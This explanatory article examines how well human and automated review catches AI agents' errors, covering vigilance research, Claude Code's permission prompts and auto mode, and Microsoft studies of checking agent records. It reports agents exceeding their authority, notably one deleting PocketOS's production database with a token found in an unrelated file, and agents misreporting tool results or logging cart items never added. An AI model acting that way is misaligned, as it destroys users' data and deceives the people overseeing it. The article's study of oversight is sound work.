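# Human review of AI agents doing routine work: how well it catches errors, what it costs and when it earns trust

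## What a human check adds to an automated workflow

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task in several steps by taking actions, such as running commands or sending messages, unlike a chatbot that only answers questions. Businesses, hospitals and public offices now give agents parts of workflows, which are jobs where the result of one step feeds the next. Agents make mistakes, and some cost money or do irreversible harm, so the organisations that run them often add a reviewer, a person who checks an AI system's action or output and can stop or change it.

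This arrangement is usually called "human in the loop". Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, trace it to three older fields. In aviation the person was there to prevent harm, in autonomous weapons to authorise consequential acts, and in machine learning to supply corrections the system could learn from. Someone who clicks "approve" for an agent today may be doing all three at once, usually while trying to do their own work.

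A human reviewer catches and corrects errors, and these can be counted. The check also takes time, causes delays and can stop work that should have gone ahead. It may make people willing to use a system they would otherwise avoid, and it may reassure customers even when the reviewer catches almost nothing.

### Where the reviewer stands

A shop might use an agent to handle refunds. The agent reads the complaint, finds the order, compares it with the returns policy, works out an amount, sends the payment and writes to the customer. The shop could place a reviewer in four positions.

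With approval before action, the agent prepares the payment and waits for a person's consent. This suits irreversible steps, because the person can still prevent the harm. However, work stops until somebody answers, and the requests pile up. Mitchell and colleagues describe the approval fatigue that tends to follow, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve after many requests, nearly all of them harmless.

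With review after action, a person reads the agent's work once it is finished. Any money has already gone out by then, so this suits jobs that the shop can undo. But the reviewer can see related steps side by side, which makes it easier to spot a mismatch, such as one between the order and the amount paid.

Checking a sample is cheaper than checking every case. Suppose a shop handles 10,000 refunds a month, gets 1% of them wrong, and has someone check 500 at random. The sample will contain about five of the 100 errors, and the other 95 will go uncorrected. Although the check fixes few errors, it shows the shop roughly how often the agent fails and what kinds of refunds it gets wrong, so the shop can fix the cause.

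With escalation, the agent initiates the review. It passes a case to a person when a rule requires it (for example, for every refund above $200) or when it is uncertain. The reviewer can then concentrate on the few cases that seem to need attention, but won't see a $40 refund that the agent gets wrong with confidence.

The shop can combine these, requiring approval for large payments and reviewing a monthly sample of the small ones. But each position exposes the reviewer to different errors at a different moment, so "a human checks it" means little unless we know at what point in the workflow the check happens.

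### From an error to a correction

A reviewer corrects an agent's error only if four conditions hold: the error shows up in what the reviewer sees, the reviewer notices it, the reviewer has the power and time to act, and the fix is correct. The probabilities multiply, so if each condition holds 90% of the time once the earlier ones have held, the reviewer corrects about 66% of errors.

An agent's errors can be especially hard for a reviewer to see. Mitchell and colleagues collect cases in which agents call a real tool with the wrong inputs, misreport what a tool returned, or write reports that conceal a failure. In the shop, the agent might pull up the wrong order at its second step. When the payment request reaches the reviewer, it shows a name, an amount and a plausible justification, and nothing on the screen looks wrong. Showing the reviewer the full record of the agent's plans, tool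 calls and drafts doesn't solve the problem, because the record is long and dense, and the agent produces it faster than a person can read it.

Bainbridge (1983) observed this need for time in *Ironies of Automation*, a short paper on process plants and flight decks. Operators running a plant by hand might come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before taking over, to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone who has to step in quickly works from minimal information. A refund reviewer with 200 requests in the queue is in much the same position, even if the job description gives them the power to refuse.

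Even a reviewer who notices an error and acts on it can get the repair wrong. In the plants Bainbridge described, an operator who was out of practice could take over and make the process swing above and below its target, then be unable to tell whether the plant or the correction was at fault. In office work, a reviewer might change the amount but leave the wrong order number in place.

### Errors over twenty steps

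Small error rates add up over a long workflow. An agent that gets each step wrong 1% of the time has about an 82% chance (0.99^20) of completing 20 steps without an error, so about 18% of its runs contain at least one.

Now put a reviewer at every step. Write p for the error rate per step and d for the catch rate, the share of the agent's errors that the reviewer notices. If the reviewer also fixes everything caught, errors survive at a rate of p(1 − d) per step, and the share of runs with a surviving error is:

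1 − (1 − p(1 − d))²⁰

A reviewer who catches 90% of errors cuts the share of faulty runs from 18% to about 2%. One who catches half cuts it to about 9.5%. One who catches 15% leaves it at about 16%, which is hard to tell from having no reviewer, although the shop still pays for 20 checks per run.

This calculation assumes that errors are independent of one another, and that the reviewer's catches are too. But an agent's errors are often linked. An agent that misreads the returns policy at step three will probably apply the misreading at every later step that depends on it. For a given average error rate, this clustering means that fewer than 18% of runs go wrong, but those that do contain many mistakes. It also gives the reviewer several chances to catch the same underlying fault, which should help.

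A second look by the same person catches fewer errors than an independent check would, because some errors are hard to see and tend to be missed both times. If each look catches 50% of errors, two independent looks would leave a quarter of them, but half remain if the same errors escape both looks. In one condition of the visual search experiments in *Deterministic miss errors in visual search are due to the target*, people who viewed the same displays twice missed the same kind of target both times on 12.8% of displays, compared with the 6.8% expected by chance.

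### When a check pays for itself

Leave trust aside for a moment and treat the check as a purchase. A review is worth its price when the loss it can be expected to prevent exceeds what it costs:

p·d·k·L > c + (1 − p)·f·r

On the left, p is the error rate and d is the catch rate, as before, k is the share of caught errors that the reviewer fixes properly, and L is the loss from an error that gets through. On the right, c is the cost of one review, f is the share of correct actions that the reviewer stops or changes (false alarms), and r is the cost of each false alarm.

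Suppose the agent errs 1% of the time, a review costs $2, the reviewer fixes every error they catch (k = 1), and there are no false alarms. With a 90% catch rate, the check saves money if an error costs more than about $222, or $2 ÷ (0.01 × 0.9). With a 15% catch rate, the threshold is about $1,333. For a $500 error, the check is therefore worthwhile at the 90% catch rate but not at 15%.

False alarms raise the break-even loss. If the reviewer wrongly stops 5% of correct actions and each costs $10 in delay and rework, every review costs about 50 cents more, and the break-even loss for the 90% reviewer rises from $222 to about $277. Botched repairs can have a larger effect. If the reviewer fixes only half of the errors they catch, the break-even loss doubles.

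L is the whole loss if a reviewer must approve the action before it happens, but only the part the shop can still recover if the review comes afterward. For a wire transfer to a stranger, that part may be close to nothing.

The inequality does not include trust. Bainbridge expected people to remain in automated systems partly because the public would not accept high-risk systems without them. A firm may reasonably pay for a human check for the same reason, but it shouldn't count that expense as error prevention, because it is paying for acceptance.

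Human review becomes harder to justify as agents improve. If the error rate drops from 1% to 0.1%, the break-even loss for the reviewer who catches 90% of errors rises from $222 to $2,222. That assumes the reviewer still catches 90% when only one action in a thousand is wrong. Psychologists have studied roughly that situation for about eighty years, and they find that the catch rate falls.

### Why people miss rare errors

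During the Second World War, British airborne radar observers searched the Bay of Biscay for German submarines. The longer they watched, the more signals they missed, despite long training and good reason to try hard. The Royal Air Force asked for a study of the problem, according to *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a US National Academies chapter. The psychologist Norman Mackworth investigated it in the laboratory.

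Shalev's *Mackworth's clock is still ticking* describes Mackworth's test, in which people watched a pointer move round a plain face one step per second and reported when it skipped a step. It skipped 12 times in 20 minutes, or about 1% of roughly 1,200 movements, the same rate as in the refund example. Some people watched for two hours. Detection dropped after the first half hour and stayed low, but a half-hour break at that point fully restored it.

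The National Academies chapter puts the early fall at about 10%, followed by a slower decline over the rest of the two hours. People also missed many signals from the start. In *The vigilance decrement* (2025), a review of 75 years of this research, curves from three laboratories begin at roughly 67% to 85% of signals detected and end at roughly 50% to 75%. Mackworth's watchers did better with feedback on their performance or after an interruption, but not when urged to be especially attentive. Researchers still disagree about the cause of the decline. Watchers may get worse at telling a signal from background, demand more evidence before they report one, or at times stop looking.

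Unlike a skip of the pointer, an agent's log stays on the screen for as long as the reviewer likes, but work by the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and his collaborators suggests that reviewers may still miss rare errors in it. They had volunteers search for tools in cluttered, overlapping images made to resemble X-rays of luggage. When a tool appeared in 2% of images, the volunteers missed a larger share of the tools than when one appeared in half, and they raised fewer false alarms. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* describes the team's later test with radiologists, who read 100 mammograms, 50 of them with cancer. The team also slipped the same 100 cases into the hospital's ordinary screening work over many months, where only three or four women in every thousand have cancer. During ordinary screening, the radiologists missed about 30% of the cancers, more than double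 their rate when half the cases were positive. The cancers were fairly subtle, but they were the same ones in both settings.

People can miss rarer targets much more often. *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, from the Association for Psychological Science, describes a game in which players looked for 78 kinds of illegal item. They spotted 92% of the targets that appeared more than 1% of the time, but 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time.

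In the cost test, p and d therefore move together. As the agent's errors become rarer, the reviewer catches a smaller share of them, so the benefit of the check shrinks faster than the error rate. It is reasonable to expect the same direction of effect when people review text, but the numbers from luggage and mammogram screening should not be applied directly, and the catch rate for a coding agent's commands needs its own measurement.

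Boredom seems to explain much of why people miss rare targets. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) analysed 60 people who searched for a letter T among Ls, with the T present in either 10% or 50% of trials. After a quarter of the trials, participants reported whether they had been thinking about the task. Once the analysis accounted for mind wandering, the target's rarity did little more to explain misses, though Dewis and colleagues don't attribute the whole effect to inattention.

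Attempts to remove the effect have mostly failed. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, list several, including making people wait before they answer and showing them which parts of the display they had not yet looked at. Planting extra targets did work. In their first experiment, 102 students searched for targets that appeared in one real trial in ten. Adding 50 trials in which targets were much more common, with feedback after each, raised the share of real targets that the students found.

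Airport security already projects fictitious weapons into X-rayed bags, and Mitchell and colleagues propose planting errors for people who oversee agents. Becker and colleagues found that the improvement in detection was for targets that resembled the planted ones. A shop that plants wrong refund amounts may therefore get reviewers who are good at catching wrong amounts but no better at catching wrong orders. Bainbridge worried that artificially raising a machine's failure rate would make operators trust it less. Telling reviewers at once that an error was planted should reduce that loss of trust, but it is still a drawback to weigh against the improvement in detection.

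A reviewer of an agent's work also sees the agent's answer, which creates a risk of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when it is wrong. *Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA, describes an experiment in which 80 students did a simulated flight task. Half had an automated aid that announced events and told them what to do. These students knew that the aid could fail and that their other instruments were always right. Out of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six that required a response. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of those six, compared with 0.18 for students without it. On six other events, the aid gave an instruction that the instruments contradicted, and the students followed it an average of 3.92 times.

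They did so even though they underestimated the aid, guessing that its instructions were right about 82% of the time when the true figure was 94%. They already expected mistakes, so warning them that the aid makes some would have added nothing to what they knew. Yet the aided group did better overall, with 88.67 correct responses out of 100 against 83.68 for the group without it. The aid reduced the total number of errors but made people poor at catching the ones it introduced.

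According to *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of laboratory studies, people become complacent about an automated task when manual tasks compete with it for their attention. This is usually the case for someone who starts an agent in order to do other work. Unlike the students in the laboratory, that person may not even have the automated task in front of them.

Bainbridge argued that designers automate the parts of a job they know how to automate and leave the operator the rest, which tends to be the hardest part. The operator must also monitor a system installed because it does the job better than the operator can, which Bainbridge called an impossible task. Operators gradually lose the skill they need to take over, since people retain knowledge and technique by using them. The first people to monitor an automated plant had run it by hand and could rely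 on that experience, but their successors would not have it. Researchers have since looked for the same loss of skill in doctors who work with AI.

Bainbridge's examples came from plants and aircraft, where the process continues while the operator thinks. Software can often wait, which makes taking over somewhat less urgent, but operators still lose practice. She suggested giving them a short period of hands-on control in every shift, or time on a simulator if that wasn't possible. Both cost money and, counterintuitively, the most successful automated systems, in which a person rarely has to step in, may need the greatest investment in training that person.

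## Approving a coding agent's commands one by one

A coding agent writes and edits software for a developer. To do this, it runs shell commands, which are typed instructions that start programs, install packages, or move and delete files. The developer can find a bad edit later in the code, but a bad command can erase a database or send a password to the wrong place without leaving any trace there. Coding tools therefore often let the developer refuse a command before it runs. Much of the evidence on how well this works comes from Anthropic, which sells the coding agent Claude Code and can count how often its users approve or refuse commands.

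### What the developer sees

Claude Code originally required developers to approve every file edit and shell command by default, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*. Developers can still choose this setting, now called Manual mode, although most read-only commands, such as listing the files in a folder, run without a prompt.

An example in Anthropic's documentation shows a box headed "Bash command" (Bash is a common program for running shell commands), with a short description, "Run the test suite", and the command itself, `npm test`. The developer can approve the command, approve it and not be asked again for similar commands, approve it and switch to auto mode, or refuse. The second and third options also reduce the number of future prompts. A developer who refuses can type a reason, which the agent takes into account as it continues. A refusal without a reason normally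 stops the agent until the developer gives it something else to do.

The approval prompt shows the command, but often not what the command will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of `python3 setup.py`, which looks routine but runs whatever code the file contains. The paper analyses 290 problem reports and finds that user review played a part in 105 of them. In 80, users had let actions through automatically, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative (some reports had both problems).

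Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115 about how they decide whether to approve an agent's actions. Practitioners considered how risky an action was, how much it could affect, whether it fitted the task and where the agent was running. Developers can often tell little of this from a one-line command, so they have to know it already or stop and find out.

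### What a 97% approval rate means

In March 2026, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accepted 93% of permission prompts. That August, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* put the figure at 97%. Anthropic takes the high rate as a sign of approval fatigue, with many users approving prompts by reflex.

The approval rate can't establish that by itself. With p, d and f again standing for the error rate, the catch rate and the rate of false alarms:

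share refused = p·d + (1 − p)·f

A 97% approval rate doesn't show how well people review commands. A perfect reviewer would refuse 3% of commands if 3% deserved it, but someone who refused 3% at random without reading them would produce the same rate, even if only 0.1% deserved refusal. The rise in approvals from 93% to 97% could mean that people became less careful, but the agent may also have proposed fewer bad commands, or the mix of users and prompts may have changed.

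Users' efforts to avoid the prompts are better evidence. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule letting some shell commands run without a prompt. According to Anthropic, 5% allowed any shell command, and another 43% allowed any program in a language such as Python, which is nearly as permissive. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks turned off altogether. An organisation might believe that a person approves every command when that person has turned off most of the prompts.

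Salerno and colleagues warn designers not to treat repeated approval as a stable preference, since it may only reflect fatigue. A developer who is tired by the fortieth prompt of the afternoon and picks "don't ask again" may create a rule that applies to every later session in that project.

An independent survey suggests that developers check commands less carefully than code. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code an agent wrote, 61% still often approved at least one type of action without close review. General laziness is an unlikely explanation, because these developers described themselves as careful reviewers of code. The answers are self-reported, and the sample came from social media, referrals and a paid survey platform, so the percentage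 may not hold for developers in general.

Developers who knew of security or privacy incidents, or of worrying practices, approved actions without close review more often than those who didn't. This doesn't show that knowledge makes people careless, because heavier users may both hear about more incidents and see more prompts. But it does suggest that telling developers about the danger won't be enough to make them review actions closely. Many of the developers also found supervising agents mentally demanding, though most said agents had lightened their workload.

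### Plans get more scrutiny

In the August figures, users rejected 39% of Claude Code's plans, 13 times the rate for individual commands. In plan mode, the agent explores the project and proposes a plan, but normally doesn't edit the source code until the developer agrees. The developer can accept the plan, edit it directly or send it back with comments, according to Anthropic's documentation.

This isn't a catch rate either, because developers also send plans back to ask for a smaller change or a different design, so many of the rejections probably had nothing to do with danger. Still, they show that users of the same product don't approve everything. A plan describes the work in ordinary language, and the developer is well placed to judge whether it matches what they wanted. Command prompts can arrive dozens of times in a session, and for each one the developer has to judge whether a line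 of code is safe while in the middle of other work.

That seems a good reason to have people review plans instead of most commands. Reviewing plans also lets the developer reject a whole approach. Salerno and colleagues point out that refusing one action is different from ruling out the approach behind it, and that permission systems should let users say which they mean. For example, someone who refuses a deletion may want the agent to use another command or to leave the files alone.

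But a plan covers only what the agent expects to do. If a password fails halfway through, the agent may improvise something nobody has approved. Asking people to set general rules in advance doesn't necessarily lead to better decisions either. Salerno and colleagues summarise an experiment by Yan in which 113 participants supervised a simulated day of agent actions. Some approved each action, some relied on an automated model, and some wrote policies about which consequences to allow. The written policies blocked less overreach than either of the other two methods, which checked each action, and people had explicitly approved most of the overreaching actions as they came up.

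### One dangerous command among many

Anthropic's response to approval fatigue was an automated reviewer, a second AI system that approves or blocks an agent's actions in place of a person. In auto mode, Claude Code lets through routine steps such as reading files and editing inside the project. The reviewer checks most other actions before they run, using the user's messages and a list of things to block. It doesn't see the agent's own explanations, so a persuasive but wrong justification can't sway it. When it blocks a command, it gives the agent a reason, and the agent usually looks for a safer route. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the person.

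To compare this with human approval, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor to work in an environment built for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated in a coding study, but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The dangerous command did not run even if the tester approved it.

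The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. The automated reviewer, given the same commands, stopped 937, or 89%. It blocked 800 that the testers had approved, while the testers blocked only six that it let through. These figures are enough to work out the rest:

| | Automated reviewer stopped it | Automated reviewer let it through | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Tester stopped it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
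| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If both had checked every command, they would have stopped 943, or 89.6%. That rate is about 0.6 percentage points higher than the automated reviewer's alone and 76 points higher than the person's alone.

Human review adds so little partly because the testers and the automated reviewer tended to miss the same commands. Testers stopped 14.6% of the commands that the automated reviewer stopped, but only six (5.2%) of the 116 it let through. If their catches had been unrelated to the automated reviewer's, they would have stopped about 16 of those 116.

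To apply the cost test, suppose one command in a thousand is dangerous and each prompt takes five seconds of a developer's time, worth 10 cents at $72 an hour. Without an automated reviewer, a developer who catches 13.6% of dangerous commands justifies the cost of checking if each dangerous command would cause more than about $735 in losses. When the developer checks commands after an automated reviewer, that threshold rises to about $17,500. Both figures leave out false alarms and the time the agent spends waiting, so the true thresholds are higher.

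About 17% of testers who met the dangerous command early in a session stopped it, compared with about 5% of those who had already answered 50 or more prompts. This fits the decline in attention that laboratory studies find, but each tester met only one dangerous command, and those who got through 50 prompts may have been fast clickers from the start. Fatigue within the session also can't be the main reason for the poor result, because about 83% of testers missed the command even when it came early. Rest breaks might prevent some of the later misses, but they wouldn't make the prompts a strong safeguard.

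### How far to trust the comparison

Anthropic sells the product and benefits when people let it run for longer, so someone else should repeat the study. Still, the gap between 13.6% and 89% is too big to explain by small choices in the analysis. Anthropic also says that among business customers who adopted auto mode, users ship about 25% more pull requests (proposed changes to a codebase). That is a real gain if auto mode caused it, but teams that adopt early may differ from others in many ways.

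The setting may matter more, because the testers had no project of their own to lose, and some may have assumed, correctly, that the test environment was safe. A developer has a stronger reason to read a command that would delete their own company's database. But the testers knew they were being evaluated, and the commands were clearly dangerous, both of which should have helped them catch the threats. It's hard to say whether the study overstates or understates how often developers miss threats. I would be surprised if real developers caught as few as 13.6% of obvious threats to their own work, but the study doesn't show that they catch most of them.

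The study also doesn't report how often either side raised false alarms, and a reviewer that blocked everything would have scored 100%. The best available figures on false alarms are from March, when Anthropic tested an earlier version of the automated reviewer on 10,000 real actions from its own staff. A quick first pass wrongly flagged 8.5% of harmless actions. A slower second look at the flagged actions cut this to 0.4%, but it also cleared some that should have been blocked. Each false alarm does little harm, because a blocked agent usually tries another way.

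The same March tests included 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what its user asked for. The automated reviewer missed 17% of them, or about nine. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be between about 9% and 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the automated reviewer had identified the danger but wrongly judged that the user had consented. For example, a request to "clean up" a proposed change doesn't give permission to overwrite its history.

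A person should have an advantage here, since developers know what they meant. The 1,053 testers had less of one because they were working on somebody else's tasks. The 52 cases don't show how large the advantage is. Some were included because an employee had refused the action, so they don't give a fair estimate of how often people catch such errors.

Anthropic also looked at real use in May and June 2026. It had a model grade the harm in sessions that its safety systems had already flagged, from accounts that had agreed to share data. Among these flagged sessions, 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live production database.

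These figures come from real projects, which answers one objection to the experiment, but they aren't rates for all sessions. Users chose their own mode and may have used manual approval for riskier work. The flagging could also distort the comparison. If a blocked command made a session more likely to be flagged, for example, the auto mode group would contain more sessions without harm, and its percentage would fall. The result is consistent with the experiment, but it can't show how much harm auto mode prevents.

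Simon Willison (2026), a developer who writes often about the security of coding agents, agreed in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* that asking people to click "OK" every few steps won't produce safe behaviour. But he noted that auto mode still let through 11% of the dangerous commands. He also wanted more independent confirmation of the claim that, in an outside test, auto mode had withstood every attempt to hijack the agent with hidden instructions. He prefers to run agents without access to data or tools that could do harm.

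Anthropic advises people to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves, despite the 13.6% catch rate. Checking one important change is a different task from answering the fiftieth prompt of the day, and the potential loss can far exceed $17,500. But the study didn't measure that kind of careful review, so the advice rests on judgement. Developers can follow it by writing a rule that forces a prompt for particular commands even in auto mode. These rules match a command's wording, so they may miss the same action written another way.

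### From approving to interrupting

Experienced users let the agent run without approving each command more often than beginners do, but they also interrupt it more often. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that people with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run with full automatic approval about 20% of the time, rising to more than 40% by 750 sessions. Users with around 10 sessions interrupted 5% of turns (a turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops), while more experienced users interrupted about 9%.

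Anthropic suggests that experienced users stop approving each step and instead watch the work, intervening when something goes wrong. That fits both trends, but there are other explanations. Someone who approves every command has less need to interrupt, because each prompt is already a chance to stop the agent. Experienced users may also take on harder tasks that need more correction. These users remain involved, but the figures don't show that they catch more errors.

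Most interruptions don't seem to be about danger, either. In a sample of 500,000, the most common reason, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or a correction. Another 17% came when the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Developers in Wu and colleagues' survey also stepped in when an agent misunderstood the task, chose an unsuitable approach or changed more than they had asked for. These interruptions are useful, and they draw on what the developer knows about the goal.

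The agent can also stop to ask for clarification. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code did this more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than people interrupted it. But an agent that is confidently wrong won't ask, and interrupting it prevents harm only if the person notices the mistake in time.

### Nine seconds at PocketOS

On 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a small company that makes booking software for car rental firms. Its founder, Jer Crane, described what happened in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*. The agent was Cursor, a coding tool made by Anysphere, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. It was working on a routine task in the staging environment, a copy of the system for testing, when its login details failed to match. It tried to fix this by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's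 cloud provider.

The agent did this with an access token, a kind of password for programs, that it found in an unrelated file. PocketOS had created the token to manage web addresses, but it also allowed the agent to delete production data. A single request deleted the volume and the backups stored with it. This took nine seconds, and Railway's system required no confirmation.

The most recent backup that PocketOS could restore was three months old. On Saturday morning, rental firms had no record of the customers who arrived to collect cars. Crane spent the day helping the firms rebuild bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. Railway later recovered the missing data.

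PocketOS had instructed the agent in writing not to take destructive steps unless asked, but nothing enforced this. Some people blamed Crane for giving the agent too much access, Information Age reported, and he replied that the agent had found the access itself. Crane also complained that Railway's tokens couldn't be limited to particular tasks. In Railway's account of the incident, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Mahmoud Abdelwahab answered that narrower tokens existed but conceded that the process for creating a token didn't make the right choice obvious.

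An ordinary approval prompt might not have saved the database. The command identified the volume by a string of letters and numbers, which did not show that it held live customer data. When Crane questioned the agent afterwards, it wrote that it had assumed the deletion would affect only the staging environment. An agent's later explanation is weak evidence of why it acted, but if it did assume this, a description written for the prompt could easily have repeated the error.

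Crane wanted cloud providers to require a confirmation that an agent can't complete by itself, such as typing the volume's name or answering a text message. The provider knows which volume is in use, so it could tell the person what is about to be deleted. These requests could also be rare if people had to approve only irreversible actions. In Anthropic's February study, a model estimated that only 0.8% of the actions agents took through the company's public programming interface were irreversible.

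Railway already gave people 48 hours to undo deleting a volume through its website, but it carried out a program's delete request at once. Railway's *Undoable volume deletes* (2026) announced the same 48-hour window for programs. A developer can now restore data that an agent deleted the day before, even if nobody was watching at the time. If an agent sends confidential data to a stranger, a delay like this can't undo the leak, so a person or an automated check still has to stop that kind of command before it runs.

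## Checking an agent's finished work from its record

Being able to undo an agent's mistake within 48 hours only helps if somebody notices the mistake in that time. When an agent has worked unattended, a person usually judges the finished job from the record the agent left.

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three Microsoft Research studies of how well people check an agent's finished work from its record. The studies used Magentic-UI, an experimental agent that browses the web, runs code and handles files. A person who opens a finished job sees the request, the agent's plan and, under each step, a line of text for every action the agent took, such as opening a page or clicking a button. Short summaries cover groups of actions. A second panel holds screenshots, and an icon beside an action opens the matching one. The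 answer appears at the end, with a summary of how the agent reached it.

A reviewer checking an agent's finished work from its record has too much information, whereas a developer approving a single command often has too little. Participants found the text and screenshots long and repetitive, and one said it was hard to go back to a job they hadn't checked straight away.

### How a small error survives

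In the first study, 12 employees of a large technology company ran three everyday tasks at the same time. All were familiar with AI agents, but none had used Magentic-UI. They could edit the plan, take over the browser or try again, so the results reflect the person and the agent working together. Excluding attempts that ran out of time or had technical problems, participants got 1 of 9 attempts wrong when adding a pizza to an online cart, 5 of 10 when collecting tuna appetizer recipes, and 10 of 12 when working out the value of an aquarium pass.

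The aquarium question was how much a family of two adults, a five-year-old and a two-year-old would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium if they visited four times in a year. Once the agent has the prices, the sum is easy:

saving = 4 × (one day's tickets for the family) − (annual passes)

In six attempts, the agent couldn't find the youth ticket price, so it used an estimate. If the estimate was $5 too low, the saving would be $20 too low, because the family goes four times. The answer would still be believable, and anyone who checked the arithmetic would find no mistake.

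Three of the six people noticed the estimate, but none of the three ended up with the right answer.

The agent made other choices that few participants saw. It assumed the family lived outside Washington State, although residents could get a different price. Only two participants noticed, one because the agent asked and the other because they were watching at the right moment. Ticket prices also varied by day, and the three participants who noticed this wanted to handle it in different ways. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues accepted the agent's default choices unless a participant had asked for something else, so they might have found more errors if they had marked more strictly.

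In most of the incorrect attempts at the recipe task, the agent didn't scroll down to the website's appetizer section, even though the section's heading was visible. A list of actions has no entry for a section the agent never read, so a reviewer could check every action and still accept an incomplete list of recipes. In the one failed pizza order, the participant read and believed a log that listed three items as added to the cart when the cart held only two.

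Some people had doubts but carried on anyway. One said, "I'm just gonna trust it," after noticing that the agent had taken aquarium prices from an unofficial website.

### Three ways to summarise the work

If the full record is too long, a good summary might help. In the second study, 12 people, eight of whom had taken part in the first, judged finished answers using three summary designs. The Flowchart showed the main actions as connected boxes. The Citation design was a short written explanation with links to the supporting screenshots. The Specification listed the requirements for a correct answer, with a tick beside each one met, followed by the agent's assumptions. For the aquarium, one assumption might be that the family doesn't live in Washington.

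The researchers made the summaries by hand so they could test the designs before building software to produce them. Each participant used each design to judge three answers, two wrong and one right, and could always open the full record.

| Design | Correct verdicts on wrong answers | Correct verdicts on right answers | Average time |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 6 min 31 s |
| Citation | 52% | 83% | 6 min 30 s |
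| Specification | 65% | 100% | 8 min 45 s |

The Specification did best on both kinds of answer but took over two minutes longer, partly because people went back to the full record more often. But the ranking is uncertain. Each design had its own questions, so the Specification may have had easier ones, and the gap between 39% and 65% is only six verdicts out of 23.

People ranked the full record last for general preference, but those who also ranked the displays by how much they would help with checking put it first, because of its detail.

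### Faster checks that found no more errors

For the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues combined the Specification with the full record. Clicking on a requirement or an assumption took the reviewer to the relevant line and screenshot, with the important part highlighted. Twelve new participants each judged four answers with the original display and four with the new one. Half the answers in each set were wrong. Participants could use the web freely and had about five minutes per answer.

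The paper reports its results as Hedges' g, which is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual results spread. A small correction keeps the figure from being too large when the sample is small. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

When people correctly spotted a wrong answer, they took 271 seconds on average with the original display and 230 with the new one. The 41-second difference, with a standard deviation of about 62 seconds, gives a corrected g of −0.65, where a negative value means less time. Over all answers, right and wrong, the new display saved only about 12 seconds (g = −0.29).

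Accuracy hardly moved, from 73% to 77% (0.18). The paper's averages contain enough information to work out the verdicts behind those percentages:

| | Original display | New display |
|---|---:|---:|
| Wrong answers caught | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Right answers rejected | 2 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| Average confidence after missing an error (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

People caught no more errors with the new display. The improvement came entirely from two fewer false alarms. People who missed an error also became more confident in their verdict (0.85). That could make a missed error more harmful, since someone with doubts might look again or ask a colleague, but the study didn't test what people would do next.

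With only 12 participants, all of these effects are uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for the time saved on caught errors runs from −1.54 to 0.12, which includes no saving. For confidence after a miss, the interval runs from 0.01 to 1.88, or from almost no effect to a very large one. For accuracy, it runs from −0.52 to 0.94, so the new display could make reviewers noticeably worse or much better. The study did not find an improvement in accuracy, but it did not rule one out.

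The catch rate is a little more certain. Across both displays, people caught 26 of 48 wrong answers, or 54%. If we treat the verdicts as independent, the true rate for people and tasks like these is probably between 40% and 67%. The conditions were fairly good for catching errors, because people had experience with agents, their only job was to judge the answer, and half of the answers were wrong. Laboratory work on rare targets suggests that they would catch a smaller share if only one answer in a hundred were wrong. Several also said they wouldn't check so thoroughly in everyday life. On the other hand, none of them had money at stake.

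The check also took nearly four minutes on average, which costs about $4.50 at $72 an hour. If an agent gets one answer in 20 wrong and the reviewer catches 54% of those, the check pays for itself only when an error costs more than about $167, even if every repair succeeds and there are no false alarms. That makes it not worth doing for a plan for a day at the aquarium, though it may be for a supplier contract. Many participants redid the task themselves, which leaves little reason to use the agent.

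### Why a reasonable process misleads

When participants in the second study accepted a wrong answer, they often said the agent had approached the task sensibly. One wrote, "I think the overall process looks quite reasonable." Others pointed to evidence on the screen, such as a screenshot for each requirement they could think of.

Participants also used the agent's process to find errors, for instance when the agent had skipped a step they would have taken. But reviewing the process is a weak test of whether the agent carried out each step properly. "Find the ticket prices, add them up, subtract the cost of the passes" is a good plan whether the agent found the youth price or guessed it.

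Suppose half of an agent's answers are wrong, and the process looks reasonable in 95% of the correct runs and 85% of the faulty ones. Seeing a reasonable process should then raise a reviewer's estimate of the chance that the answer is correct only from 50% to about 53%. A reviewer who opens the page with the youth price learns much more, because that check would expose the agent's estimated price every time.

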